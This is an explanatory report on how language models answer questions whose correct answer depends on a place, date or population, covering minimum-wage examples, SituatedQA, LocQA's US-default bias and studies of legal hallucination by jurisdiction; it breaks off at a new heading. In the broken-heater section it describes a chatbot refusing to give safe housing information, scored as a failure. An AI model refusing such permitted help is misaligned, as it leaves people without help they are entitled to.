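# How language models handle questions whose correct answer depends on a scope qualifier

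## What a scope qualifier is and where it can be lost

A scope qualifier is a word or phrase that states a condition under which a claim holds, such as "in California", "as of 2015" or "in adults". Many everyday facts need one. The legal minimum wage differs between states and changes over time, regulators approve a medicine for one disease but not another, and a treatment that works in adults may fail in children. When a language model misses such a condition, its answer is often true of some other place, year or group of people. The error is hard to catch because a reader who looks up the answer may well find a reputable source that supports it.

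A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Instruction tuning is a later round of training that teaches the model to follow requests. In closed-book answering, the model uses only what it learned in training. In retrieval, a search program first finds passages that look relevant, and the model answers with those passages included in its input.

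### One wage, several correct answers

The scope of a claim is the set of conditions under which someone asserts it: the place, date, dose, population or approval regime. A convenient notation comes from Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, a test of how passages about the wrong scope mislead models. They write s for a scope and v(s) for the value that the sources support at that scope. Take the basic state minimum wage in California:

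- v(California, 1 January 2015) = $9.00
- v(California, 1 January 2016) = $10.00

California's minimum wage rose from $8.00 to $9.00 on 1 July 2014 and to $10.00 on 1 January 2016, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *History of California Minimum Wage*. The correct answer to a question about the state's minimum wage on 31 December 2015 is therefore $9.00.

If a question is about California on 1 January 2015, that place and date are the target scope, s. $10.00 is a lure, which is a wrong answer that would be right for a different scope. The lure is v(s′), where s′ differs from s in exactly one qualifier and v(s′) differs from v(s).

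Changing the place works the same way. The U.S. Department of Labor keeps a table of the rates in force at the start of each year, which includes these:

| Place | 1 January 2015 | 1 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| California | $9.00 | $10.00 |
| Oregon | $9.25 | $9.75 |
| Texas | $7.25 | $7.25 |

Texas is an exception because its rate stayed at $7.25 in every year from 2010 to 2024. If someone asks about Texas without giving the year, the question still has one correct answer as long as they mean a year in that period. A missing qualifier is a problem only when v differs across the scopes the person might plausibly mean.

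Place and date do not always determine the correct minimum wage either. Berkeley had its own minimum of $10.00 from 1 October 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Timeline of minimum wage increases in California* (2016), so on 1 January 2015 that figure was correct for Berkeley but not for the state. In 2017 the state rate began to depend on employer size, with a minimum of $10.50 for employers with 26 or more employees and $10.00 for the rest. The federal table gives only one California figure for each year, so this qualifier is lost in an official source before a model is involved. The table lists the small employers' rate for 2017 and the large employers' rate ($11.00) for 2018, with no footnote on either.

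California's statewide minimum wage is $16.90 an hour as of December 2026, but the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Minimum Wage Frequently Asked Questions* lists higher minimums for fast-food workers, some health care workers and a number of cities. The department announced in *California's minimum wage set to increase to $17.40 per hour* (2026) that the statewide rate will rise to $17.40 on 1 January 2027. No question can include every such condition, so in practice the stated scope should be narrow enough to leave one answer at the precision the person wants. Wang and colleagues meet this standard by asking for the recorded basic state rate on a given date and setting aside exemptions and worker coverage.

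### Kinds of qualifier

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a qualifier by what it does: it is the exact phrase in a clear question that pins down a single answer. Delete the phrase and several answers become plausible, which is also how that study manufactures ambiguous questions. The kinds that matter most in the research are these:

- Jurisdiction: the first COVID-19 vaccine to win authorization was AstraZeneca's in South Korea and Pfizer's in the United States.
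- Date: Reggie Miller held the NBA record for three-point shots as of 2005, Ray Allen as of 2014.
- Approval status: a vaccine may have authorization for emergency use and still lack a full licence.
- Dose: paracetamol is safe for most healthy adults up to about 4 grams a day, and well above that it can destroy the liver.
- Population: a vaccine that regulators have authorized for adults may have no authorization for small children.
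- Named entity: Ohio has an Adams Township in Clinton County, with 2,091 people at the 2010 census, and another in Coshocton County, with 790.

The vaccine and basketball answers come from *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), the dataset that much of this research began with. One of its questions is "Which COVID-19 vaccines have been authorized for adults in the US?" It has qualifiers for approval status, population and jurisdiction, but it still has no single answer because it lacks a date.

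*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) uses the word "scope" only for level of detail, as when the answer to where the First World War took place could be Europe, the Western Front or a single battle. It has a separate category for versions of a work ("Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014). This report uses "scope" for both.

### Hedges and quantifiers are something else

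A hedge is a word, such as "may" or "possible", that lowers the certainty of a claim. "The minimum wage in California in 2015 may have been $9.00" has the same scope as the plain statement but expresses less confidence. Removing "in 2015" from the plain statement leaves the confidence unchanged but extends the claim to years for which it is false. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of whether models can back their clinical claims with quotations, accordingly treats "scope inflation" and "strength inflation" as separate errors. It counts a claim as inflating scope only if the quotation itself states a narrower population. If the quotation doesn't mention the population, the claim is an unsupported addition.

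Linguists use "scope" for a point of grammar. "Every farmer owns a donkey" can mean that for each farmer there is some donkey, or that there is one donkey which all the farmers own together. In logical notation the two readings differ in the order of the quantifiers:

- ∀y [farmer(y) → ∃x (donkey(x) ∧ owns(y, x))]
- ∃x [donkey(x) ∧ ∀y (farmer(y) → owns(y, x))]

Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, tested models on 153 sentences of this type for which people strongly prefer one reading. GPT-4, now several generations old, picked the preferred reading 98% of the time, compared with 90% for a separate group of people. This shows that GPT-4 handled the grammar well, but it has no bearing on whether a model can recall what employers in California had to pay in 2015.

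### Four ways to lose a qualifier

1. The user leaves it out. "What's the minimum wage?" has neither place nor date, and a model that answers anyway has to supply both. The scope it falls back on is its default scope.
2. The model recalls another version. The question is about California on 1 January 2015, nothing is missing, and the closed-book answer is $10.00. Training text contains the California rate for many different years, and the model has produced the wrong one.
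3. A supplied passage concerns another scope. The search program returns a notice about the 2016 rate, and the model copies the figure. The notice is accurate; it is an out-of-scope passage, true of a different date than the one in question.
4. The model's own text drops it. A document gives $9.00 as the rate from July 2014 to the end of 2015, and the summary reads "California's minimum wage is $9.00". This is overgeneralization, a restatement that covers more people, times or cases than its source does.

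These losses call for different remedies. Asking the user a question can repair an omission, but it doesn't help with faulty recall, where the user has already given every condition. One loss can also cause another. If someone stores that undated summary and a search program later retrieves it, the next model receives a passage with no date to check against the question.

### What a model may reply when a qualifier is missing

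Suppose the question is simply "What is the minimum wage in California?" and the context leaves open whether the person means today's rate or the rate in some past year. Four replies are acceptable:

- Ask: "For which date?" This is a clarifying question.
- State the assumed scope: "Assuming you mean the statewide rate today, $16.90."
- List the variants: "$9.00 in 2015, $10.00 in 2016, $16.90 now."
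- Abstain: decline to choose an answer, because the information does not settle it.

Stating the assumption and listing the variants both produce conditional answers, meaning answers that come with the conditions under which they are correct.

Published standards differ on whether a bare "$16.90" is acceptable. Under the grading rules of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of questions that models should not answer outright, a model fails if it gives a single answer with no disclaimer to an underspecified question, and passes if it asks for clarification or covers several perspectives. (The benchmark counts all passing replies as "abstention", a wider use of the word than the one here.) OpenAI is more permissive. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models obey their developers' rules, reproduces an OpenAI rule that allows the assistant to guess the most likely interpretation. Under that rule,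 the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of bothering the user, and in most cases attempt an answer and mention that more information would help. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI likewise tells the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user and to ask "as appropriate".

A chatbot seldom has a good reason not to state the scope it assumes, since doing so takes half a sentence and lets the user correct it. OpenAI is right to consider the burden on users, who would find it tiresome if a chatbot responded to every wage question with a list of its own questions.

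Whether a model should ask or abstain depends on whether it has the knowledge to answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) bases the choice on why a model's answers to the same question vary. The model should ask if each answer fits a different reading ("in the US", "in Canada"), and abstain if it is making up facts. In that study's experiments the problem was often missing knowledge, which limited how much a clarifying question could help. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes a stricter rule among the policies it compares: ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that the model can reliably give, and abstain if it can give none under any reading. By this rule a model should not ask which year between 2010 and 2024 someone means for Texas, since the rate was the same throughout. But a model that can reliably give California's rate and not Oregon's would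 also have no reason to ask which state the user lives in, and a user in Oregon would get California's figure. Stating that the figure is for California would keep that user from mistaking it for Oregon's.

Models have tended to answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie tested ten models from the GPT (3.5 to 4.1), Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 families, all since superseded, on 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. Typically more than 95% of responses contained an answer, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. But when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%.

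### SituatedQA and the first measurements

Zhang and Choi were the first to measure the problem systematically. They studied two types of context, temporal and geographical, and counted a question as context-dependent if its answer differed between two dates or two places. Roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a standard collection of real search queries, met that definition.

The annotation had three stages. First, annotators marked each question yes, maybe or no for dependence on time or place, and a question counted as dependent if at least two of them said yes. Few questions depended on an unstated place, because earlier datasets tended to exclude such questions as ambiguous, so Zhang and Choi made their own by using software to find and remove a place name from a question. Second, crowdworkers with access to Wikipedia collected the answers. For questions that depended on time, they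 recorded the current answer, the previous one and the dates of change. For questions that depended on place, they checked the original answer and added up to two more places with their answers. Third, other workers checked the results.

Zhang and Choi tested a retrieval system, DPR, and a closed-book model, BART-large, both tiny and long obsolete by present standards. Each received the bare question, then the question with a qualifier attached ("as of 2017", "in Tokyo"), and then the same again after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The scores are percentages of answers that matched the reference exactly:

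| | Retrieval, date | Closed-book, date | Retrieval, place | Closed-book, place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 19.4 | 16.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Qualifier added | 18.6 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 14.5 |
| Qualifier added, after fine-tuning | 23.0 | 18.3 | 26.5 | 16.8 |

Zhang and Choi themselves scored 57.0 on a sample of the date questions and 34.0 on the place questions. These scores look low partly because exact matching treats "5 July 1945" and "July 5, 1945" as different answers.

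Naming the place quadrupled the retrieval system's score. Naming the date made no difference overall because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The score rose from 14.2 to 18.5 if the date given was the day the answer first became true, but adding an irrelevant date to questions whose answers had never changed lowered it from 44.2 to 28.8. Replacing a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a 2021 one helped less than one might expect. The system still answered only 11.5% of questions with recently changed answers correctly, compared with 26.6% of those with unchanged answers.

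Many of the wrong answers were lures, correct for a place other than the intended one. When the question named no place, 6.1% of the retrieval system's answers were right for the intended place, and 22.6% were right for some place in the annotators' records. When the question named the place, the figures were 25.0% and 30.7%, so the system still sometimes answered for somewhere else. Zhang and Choi also compared results on the bare questions by intended place, and concluded that the models leaned heavily towards the United States and India. The retrieval system was right on 23.8% of the American questions, 10.0% of the Indian ones and 2.9% of those about rarely mentioned places. However, there were only 42 American questions and 20 Indian ones. The Indian figure amounts to two correct answers, so the evidence for a lean towards the United States is stronger.

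## Which country's rules a model assumes when the question names none

SituatedQA gave only weak evidence that models tend to assume the United States. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 newer models in 12 languages for the same tendency. Its dataset, LocQA, has 44 questions about facts that vary by country, such as the legal drinking age, the national emergency number and the date of the constitution. No question names a country, so its language is the only clue to who is asking.

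For each language, bilingual annotators recorded the correct answers for countries with at least a million native speakers. French has seven such countries in the dataset, Japanese has one, and Spanish has 20, including the United States. The 49 pairs of country and language, called "locales", give 2,156 answers in total. The models tested include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, all of which now have stronger successors, as well as many models that anyone can download. In the main test, each model received only the question. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then identified which of the recorded answers each reply gave as correct. Its verdicts matched human ones in 92% of the 80 cases that the researchers checked.

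### Measuring the lean towards the United States

A simple count of American answers would exaggerate the lean, because other countries often have the same rule. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the rate at which the US answer would be right anyway:

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs, the observed frequency, is the share of questions for which the model's reply includes the US answer. P_exp, the expected frequency, is the share of a language's locales whose correct answer matches the US one, averaged over the questions. The researchers calculate B_US for each of the 11 non-English languages and take the mean.

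Take the legal drinking age, which is 21 in the United States and 20 in Japan. Each reply below adds the amount in the last column to the total for its language, before division by the number of questions:

| Language of the question | Reply | Observed | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japanese | 21 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Japanese | 20 in Japan, 21 in the US | 1 | 0 | 1 |
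| Indonesian | 21 | 1 | at least ½ | at most ½ |

The correction applies in the last row. Indonesian has two locales, Indonesia and Malaysia, and Indonesia's drinking age is also 21. The reply "21" therefore counts for at most half as much as it does in Japanese, and for nothing if the recorded age for Malaysia is also 21. The formula makes no similar adjustment for the third reply, which is correct and clearly labelled but scores the same as a wrong one.

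B_US averaged 0.24 across the 32 models. Replies included the US answer 50% of the time, compared with an expected 26%. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, a small open model, to 0.42 for Grok 4. A model can also score low because it often refuses or rambles, which gives it fewer chances to give the US answer. The judging model found no recorded answer in 18.2% of replies, and scores rose with the share of replies that contained an identifiable answer (a correlation of 0.80). The ranking of the models stayed much the same when Mor-Lan and colleagues left out the replies with no recorded answer.

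The lean was strongest in questions about the state and country (0.30) and almost absent in those about law (0.05). The law score is weak evidence about legal questions in general, because the category has only three questions, on jaywalking, paid holiday and pepper spray, and the US answer was already correct for 54% of the locales. Questions about the drinking age, parental leave and turning right on a red light also concern law, but they are in the "state and country" category.

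### Replacing the local answer or adding to it

Mor-Lan and colleagues also sorted the replies by what happened to the local answer:

- Erasure (6.5% of replies): the US answer takes the place of the local one. A model that was asked in French when the constitution was signed gave 17 September 1787.
- Intrusion (17.5%): the reply gives the local answer and adds the US one. Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, a model listed +82 for Korea, +1 for the US and Canada, and +81 for Japan.
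- Selection (8.7%): several countries share the language, and the reply gives an answer that is also the American one. In Spanish a model gave the emergency number as 911, which is right in Mexico and the United States but not in Spain, where it is 112.

Another 1.4% of replies explicitly used the United States for comparison. The remaining replies with the US answer matched it by coincidence.

It is hard to call the Korean reply an error, because a reader in Seoul finds the right code next to the word "Korea" and a Korean speaker in Los Angeles also finds the one they need. B_US therefore overstates how often people get the wrong country's rule. The combined rate of erasure and selection, about 15% of replies, better indicates how often a reply could mislead someone, though even that rate includes the 911 reply, which is correct for a Spanish speaker in Mexico.

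The same distinction matters for the study's most striking claim, that instruction tuning makes the lean worse. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after tuning, giving both versions three neutral examples, such as "What is 2+2?", so that the untuned models would also reply in the right format. In every model family, the tuned version had a higher B_US. But tuned models also listed more answers per question, and this increase was closely correlated with the rise in B_US (0.95). Tuning seems mainly to have made the models add the US answer to the local one, which is a much milder fault than replacing it. But Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that tuned models consistently used the United States as the second example, whatever the language of the question.

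### Which countries a list leaves out

A list of answers helps only if the user's country is on it. Mor-Lan and colleagues measured which countries models favour within a language by dividing each locale's share of the matches in the replies by its share in the data. A result above 1 means the locale is over-represented. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina were over-represented, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador were under-represented. In French, France was over-represented, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were under-represented. In English, the United States was over-represented, while South Africa, New Zealand and Australia were under-represented.

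Populous countries did better, but not in proportion to their size. A tenfold increase in the number of speakers was associated with a rise of only 0.19 in the ratio, and the logarithm of the number of speakers accounted for 41% of the variation between locales. The rest presumably depends partly on how much text each country puts online. Someone in Honduras who asks about the retirement age would benefit more from a clarifying question than from a list of the rules in Mexico, Spain and the United States.

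### Language as a cue to jurisdiction

The language of a question doesn't reliably show which country it is about. French is an official language in 29 countries, and an immigrant may well ask about a new country's rules in the language of the old one. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested whether models still infer the country from the language. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services in English and Chinese, each a phrase that names no country, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They gave the prompts to four models from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

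Each prompt went to each model with three different system prompts. (A system prompt is an instruction that whoever runs a chatbot places before the user's text.) In one condition Wang and Suresh supplied none. In another they told the model to be helpful, direct and concise, and in the last to give only its single best answer. This produced 2,520 replies, and an annotator labelled each one by hand with the country whose rules it used. Pooled over the seven models, the percentages are:

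| Language and system prompt | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| English, helpful | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| English, one answer | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Chinese, none | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Chinese, helpful | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
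| Chinese, one answer | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

A system prompt demanding one answer raised the share of English replies that used American rules from 23.6% to 74.5%. In Chinese, about half of the replies used China's rules under every system prompt. The increase in English came from models committing to one country instead of comparing several. Among the English replies that used a single country's rules, the American share was nearly the same without a system prompt (83%) as with the demand (82%). A company that tells its chatbot to give a single direct answer may therefore be removing the comparisons that would have alerted a user in Canada or Ireland that the answer might not apply to them.

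The prompt's language mattered much more than the developer's home country. The Chinese developers' models used China's rules in 51.3% of their replies to Chinese prompts and 3.3% of their replies to English ones. The American developers' models used US rules in 42.9% of their replies to English prompts and 0.7% of their replies to Chinese ones. The difference between languages was in the same direction for all seven models.

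A single annotator labelled the replies, although a second person who independently relabelled 150 of them agreed on 83.3%. The labels record which country's rules a reply used, not whether it described them correctly. They also put a reply that begins "In the United States" in the same category as one that cites the Internal Revenue Service without mentioning any country. The first reply tells the user that its answer applies to one country, so 74.5% is not the rate at which replies assumed a country without saying so.

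The Chinese wording is also a stronger clue to the country than the English. The prompts are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one uses the mainland legal term for administrative reconsideration. Wang and Suresh therefore do not claim to have separated the effect of language from the effects of the translated wording or of hidden instructions that the companies may add.

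The audit offers two possible explanations for the pattern but cannot separate them. English training text mentions American institutions far more often than those of other countries, just as Chinese text mostly discusses the mainland's, and the people who rate replies during later training may be disproportionately American. In LocQA, models leaned towards the United States before instruction tuning and more so after it, which gives some support to both explanations.

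### Other clues to where the user is

Naming the place in a question works better than relying on the question's language to imply it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin et al., 2025) compared English questions that named a culture with questions in the local language that did not. With the models of that time, naming the culture usually raised the score by more than 10 percentage points. For one small multilingual model working in Bengali, the gain was 68 points. How accurate legal answers are once the question names the place is a separate question.

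A conversation often contains other clues to the user's country, such as a shop or the format of a phone number. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations with such clues for ten countries and ended each with a question about a picture, such as what temperature it shows. A reply was correct if it used the units or currency of the user's country. After a single clue, the best model in each family could name the country about 80% of the time when asked directly, but the units in these models' replies improved much more slowly with additional clues. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed this gap for the bigger ones, which suggests that they often had the information but failed to apply it.

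When there were no clues to where the user was from, the models mostly declined to guess, and when they did guess, they most often chose the United States. Yet they answered mainly in metric units, which few Americans use for the temperature or the size of a room. The default scope can therefore differ from one kind of fact to another, and a model that assumes American tax law may still give distances in kilometres. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that models write American English unless told otherwise, and that asking for British English reduces this without always eliminating it. However, the spelling in a reply does not indicate which country's law the answer is based on.

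Some chatbots can also search a user's earlier conversations, which may well reveal the country. But these searches look for similar content, and a chat that reveals that someone lives in Britain may have nothing in common with a later request for "reliable mobile carriers". *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases, with some of its location questions taken from SituatedQA. On the 895 hardest queries, which depended on the user's location, age, or religion and culture, a standard search placed a relevant conversation among its top five results less than 1% of the time. The best system tested did so about 3% of the time.

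### US defaults in answers to real queries

LocQA's questions and Wang and Suresh's prompts are artificial, and people who use chatbots often give more context. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, collected 3,077 English queries from records of real conversations and used such queries to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A judging model scored the replies for US bias in three steps:

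1. Look for a sign of the country in the query. Naming a US state or a W-2 tax form points to the United States, and "NHS" points to Britain.
2. If there is no such sign, look for American defaults in the reply, such as the Food and Drug Administration as the authority, dollar amounts as the norm, or US employment law as if it applied everywhere.
3. Fail the reply if it has any of these without a clear caveat. It passes if it prominently labels the information as American or tells the user to check local rules.

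Under this rule "In the US the limit is $250,000; check your own country's scheme" passes, and the same figure on its own fails. This is a better test of what could mislead someone than B_US, which takes no account of labels. The failure rates, in percent, were as follows ("analytical" queries call for advice, comparison or judgement and not just a fact):

| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, web search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, web search |
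|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 20.6 |

Overall, 9.13% of replies failed without web search and 13.13% with it, even though search gives the model access to every country's official websites. Gemini failed less often with search, but Claude's failure rate roughly doubled. Ceron and colleagues tested only whether search reduced failures, so they report no significance test for the increase. A plausible cause is that an English search that names no country returns many American pages, which the model then repeats.

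These rates cover all kinds of queries, including many for which the country is irrelevant, such as one about foods high in protein. The failure rate must be higher among questions that do depend on the country, but the study doesn't report it. The rates are also less reliable than their decimal places imply. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand, and their agreement on this criterion was weak even after discussion (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One of their examples of US bias shows why. A user asked for the easiest way to make the most money, and the reply suggested Craigslist and the delivery service DoorDash. That advice is less useful in Portugal, but it is a much milder case of US bias than giving a Portuguese user American tax rules.

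### A question about a broken heater

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that a legal answer should count as reliable only if an authority backs each important claim in it, and only if that authority applies in the right place, at the right date and to the facts of the case. In one of their examples a tenant writes that the landlord will not repair the heat and asks how many days there are to file a claim. The tenant doesn't say where they live. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three replies themselves to show how they would score them:

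- The universal answer says that the tenant generally has 30 days. It fails, because it states a deadline without a jurisdiction, a statute or a court.
- The refusal says that the system cannot give legal advice about housing. It contains nothing false, but it fails as a response because it withholds help that would be safe to give.
- The scoped answer says that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum. It offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks for the tenant's location and the date they gave notice. It passes.

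The universal answer is the most dangerous because the tenant has no reason to doubt it. If the real deadline is shorter than 30 days, a tenant who relies on the answer could lose the claim. Under the proposed scoring, a reply that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for how it handled the request, even if the rest is helpful.

When a question leaves out a condition, giving the answer for each case is sometimes better than asking the user. In another of their examples, a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The ordinary limit is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. If the user had not named the opponent, a model could give both limits and say when each applies. It can't do that for the tenant, because there are far too many possible combinations of place, lease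 and forum to list.

### Is the likeliest country a reasonable default?

One objection is that defaulting to the most likely country is a sensible guess. If most people who ask about tax in English are American, American rules will be right more often than any others, and people elsewhere can name their country.

This is a sound defence of the first guess, but it doesn't justify leaving the guess unstated, since an answer that opens with "In the United States" is just as useful to Americans. It also doesn't cover LocQA's cases of erasure, since someone who asks in French about "the constitution" is very unlikely to mean the American one.

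It also assumes that people will notice when an answer is for the wrong country. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report that accountants spent the 2026 tax season correcting AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. Newcomers to a country are even less likely to notice, because they don't yet know its institutions. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location when the answer depends heavily on it, or else begin by stating which country the answer is for. They acknowledge that frequent questions would be a burden on the same newcomers. (Developers can train models to ask for a missing place, but the training also has to teach them when not to.)

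A country label is sometimes too broad. Housing law in the United States differs from state to state, so telling the tenant with the broken heater "In the United States you have 30 days" would be no better founded than giving the same answer without the country. It might do more harm, since a tenant in Ohio would take the label as confirmation that the deadline applied to them.

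## How accurate legal answers are when the place is named

If the tenant with the broken heater says they live in Ohio, the model no longer has to infer the state, but it still has to give Ohio's law correctly. Models are often unreliable on local law, and they are much more reliable for some places than for others.

### The same problems in three cities

Comparing a model's knowledge of the law in two places is hard because no two bodies of law match in size or subject. For *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) therefore started with people's problems, taking 100 posts about housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic from a Reddit legal advice forum. They rewrote each post as a short scenario that gave no hint of its location, then set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and gave it to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models were current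 in late 2024 but now have much stronger successors.

The model had to answer the question, cite the exact provision behind its answer and summarize that provision. Curran and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and kept the most frequent reply. Two of them, both qualified lawyers, looked up the provision and compared it with the summary. They labelled the summary a minor hallucination if it was right in most essential respects but not all, and a major one if it was worse than that. These are the percentages for the three models together:

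| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45 | 24 |
| London | 55 | 37 |
| Sydney | 61 | 46 |

These rates include citation errors, so they don't measure how often people would have received wrong advice. One model correctly answered that a Los Angeles landlord can keep a deposit for 21 days, but it cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1), which counted as a minor hallucination. In one of the major hallucinations, a model answered that a Sydney court can issue a warrant if a defendant flees before trial, but it cited a section about offenders whose parole has been revoked. The lawyers scored the summary of the cited section and not the advice, which may have been sound.

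The problems were the same in every city, so the gap can't come from Sydney's users asking about harder topics, but it could come from how each place organizes its law. California puts most of the relevant rules into a few large codes, so the Los Angeles replies cited 37 different laws, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. The design also doesn't show where a wrong rule came from, because an invented rule and a Melbourne rule applied to Sydney get the same label.

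### National and local law

In Sydney the hallucination rate depended heavily on which level of government made the law. Employment law is mostly federal, and the models hallucinated in 41% of employment cases, about the same as in Los Angeles (43%). The state of New South Wales makes tenancy law, and the models hallucinated in 79% of housing cases, compared with 55% in Los Angeles. All 32 replies that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act contained a hallucination. Curran and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, but they suggest that models learn less about smaller jurisdictions because there is less text about them online.

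*CIVI* (2026), a test of models that search for civic information, found a similar pattern. Averaged over ten models, accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones. The best and worst countries differed by only 4.3 points. The change from the federal to the municipal level varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 22.5 points, while GPT-5.4's rose by 1.9.

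### Another state's number

Newer models still make many mistakes when the question states every condition. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked two of them for the income limits of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Each question gave the date (July 2025), the state and an exact definition of the limit. The 153 questions covered three limits for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and each model answered every question twice. The models worked closed-book, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better in ordinary use.

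| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy limit correct | 59% | 57% |
| Infant limit correct | 48% | 68% |
| Parent limit correct | 21% | 28% |
| Another state's current value, given both times | 10 items | 25 items |

The last row counts lures. For example, when asked about infants in New Mexico, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's income limit of 405% of the federal poverty level.

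Lures are hard to count because a wrong answer can match both another state's limit and an earlier limit from the state in question. Claude, for example, gave 41% as the limit for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Counting every match with another state gives 37 lures for Claude and 47 for GPT. Feng's main count excludes values that the state itself has had since 2018, the same limit under another reporting convention, and a few standard federal figures. A stricter count also excludes any other number in the official data for that state, which leaves 8 for Claude and 15 for GPT.

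Even some of those may be coincidences. The 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a wrong guess in the usual range will often match some state's figure. Feng also tested whether values that a model correctly gave for one state tended to reappear as its answers for others. The test found no significant effect, but it could easily have missed a real one. Both models clearly gave many wrong figures when the state was named, but how often they were recalling another state's rule is much less certain.

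### Does the language of the question matter?

A question's language strongly affects which country's rules a model uses when the question names no country, but seems to matter much less once the question names the law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) wrote 60 questions about the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and 60 about Saudi Arabia's, and put each to three free or open models in both Arabic and English. On the questions that asked which article governs a given matter, the models were right 94 to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7 to 40% for the Saudi law.

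The differences between languages were small and inconsistent. Across all the questions, Nemotron-3-Super scored 63% in English and 58% in Arabic, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 55% in English and 64% in Arabic. Usage limits cut the study to 372 of 720 planned replies, but the gap between the two laws is far too large for the missing replies to explain.

When models invented a citation, they generally chose a real article of the Saudi law on another subject, which is harder for a non-expert to spot. They did not borrow their wrong answers from the better-known GDPR. Some questions asked about rights that the GDPR grants in a well-known article and the Saudi law doesn't contain, such as the right to move one's data to another service. In 15 replies to such questions, no model gave the GDPR's article number.

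*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany, since two laws are too few to separate the effect of the legal system from the effect of how much people have written about each law. If a 16-year-old buys an online membership, for instance, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China, but in California the minor may be able to cancel it. When the question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose the right answer at least 98% of the time.

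That figure is weak evidence of how well the models know the law. The questions were multiple-choice, and Yang and colleagues kept only those on which three other models agreed with one another and cited acceptable sources, which removed many of the questions that models find hard. Even so, the three tested models did much worse on citations, scoring between 46 and 61 on a scale where 100 means citing exactly the right sources.

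In a harder task, the models had to choose the correct conclusion for each of the three jurisdictions from a pool of candidates. Claude matched all three correctly 87% of the time, GPT 44% and Gemini 41%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can know the rules without reliably tying each one to its legal system. But GPT got each jurisdiction right only 47 to 51% of the time, so it usually got all three right or nearly all wrong. If it had only mixed up two jurisdictions, it would still have gotten the third right, so the format of the task may be part of the problem.

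### Looking the answer up

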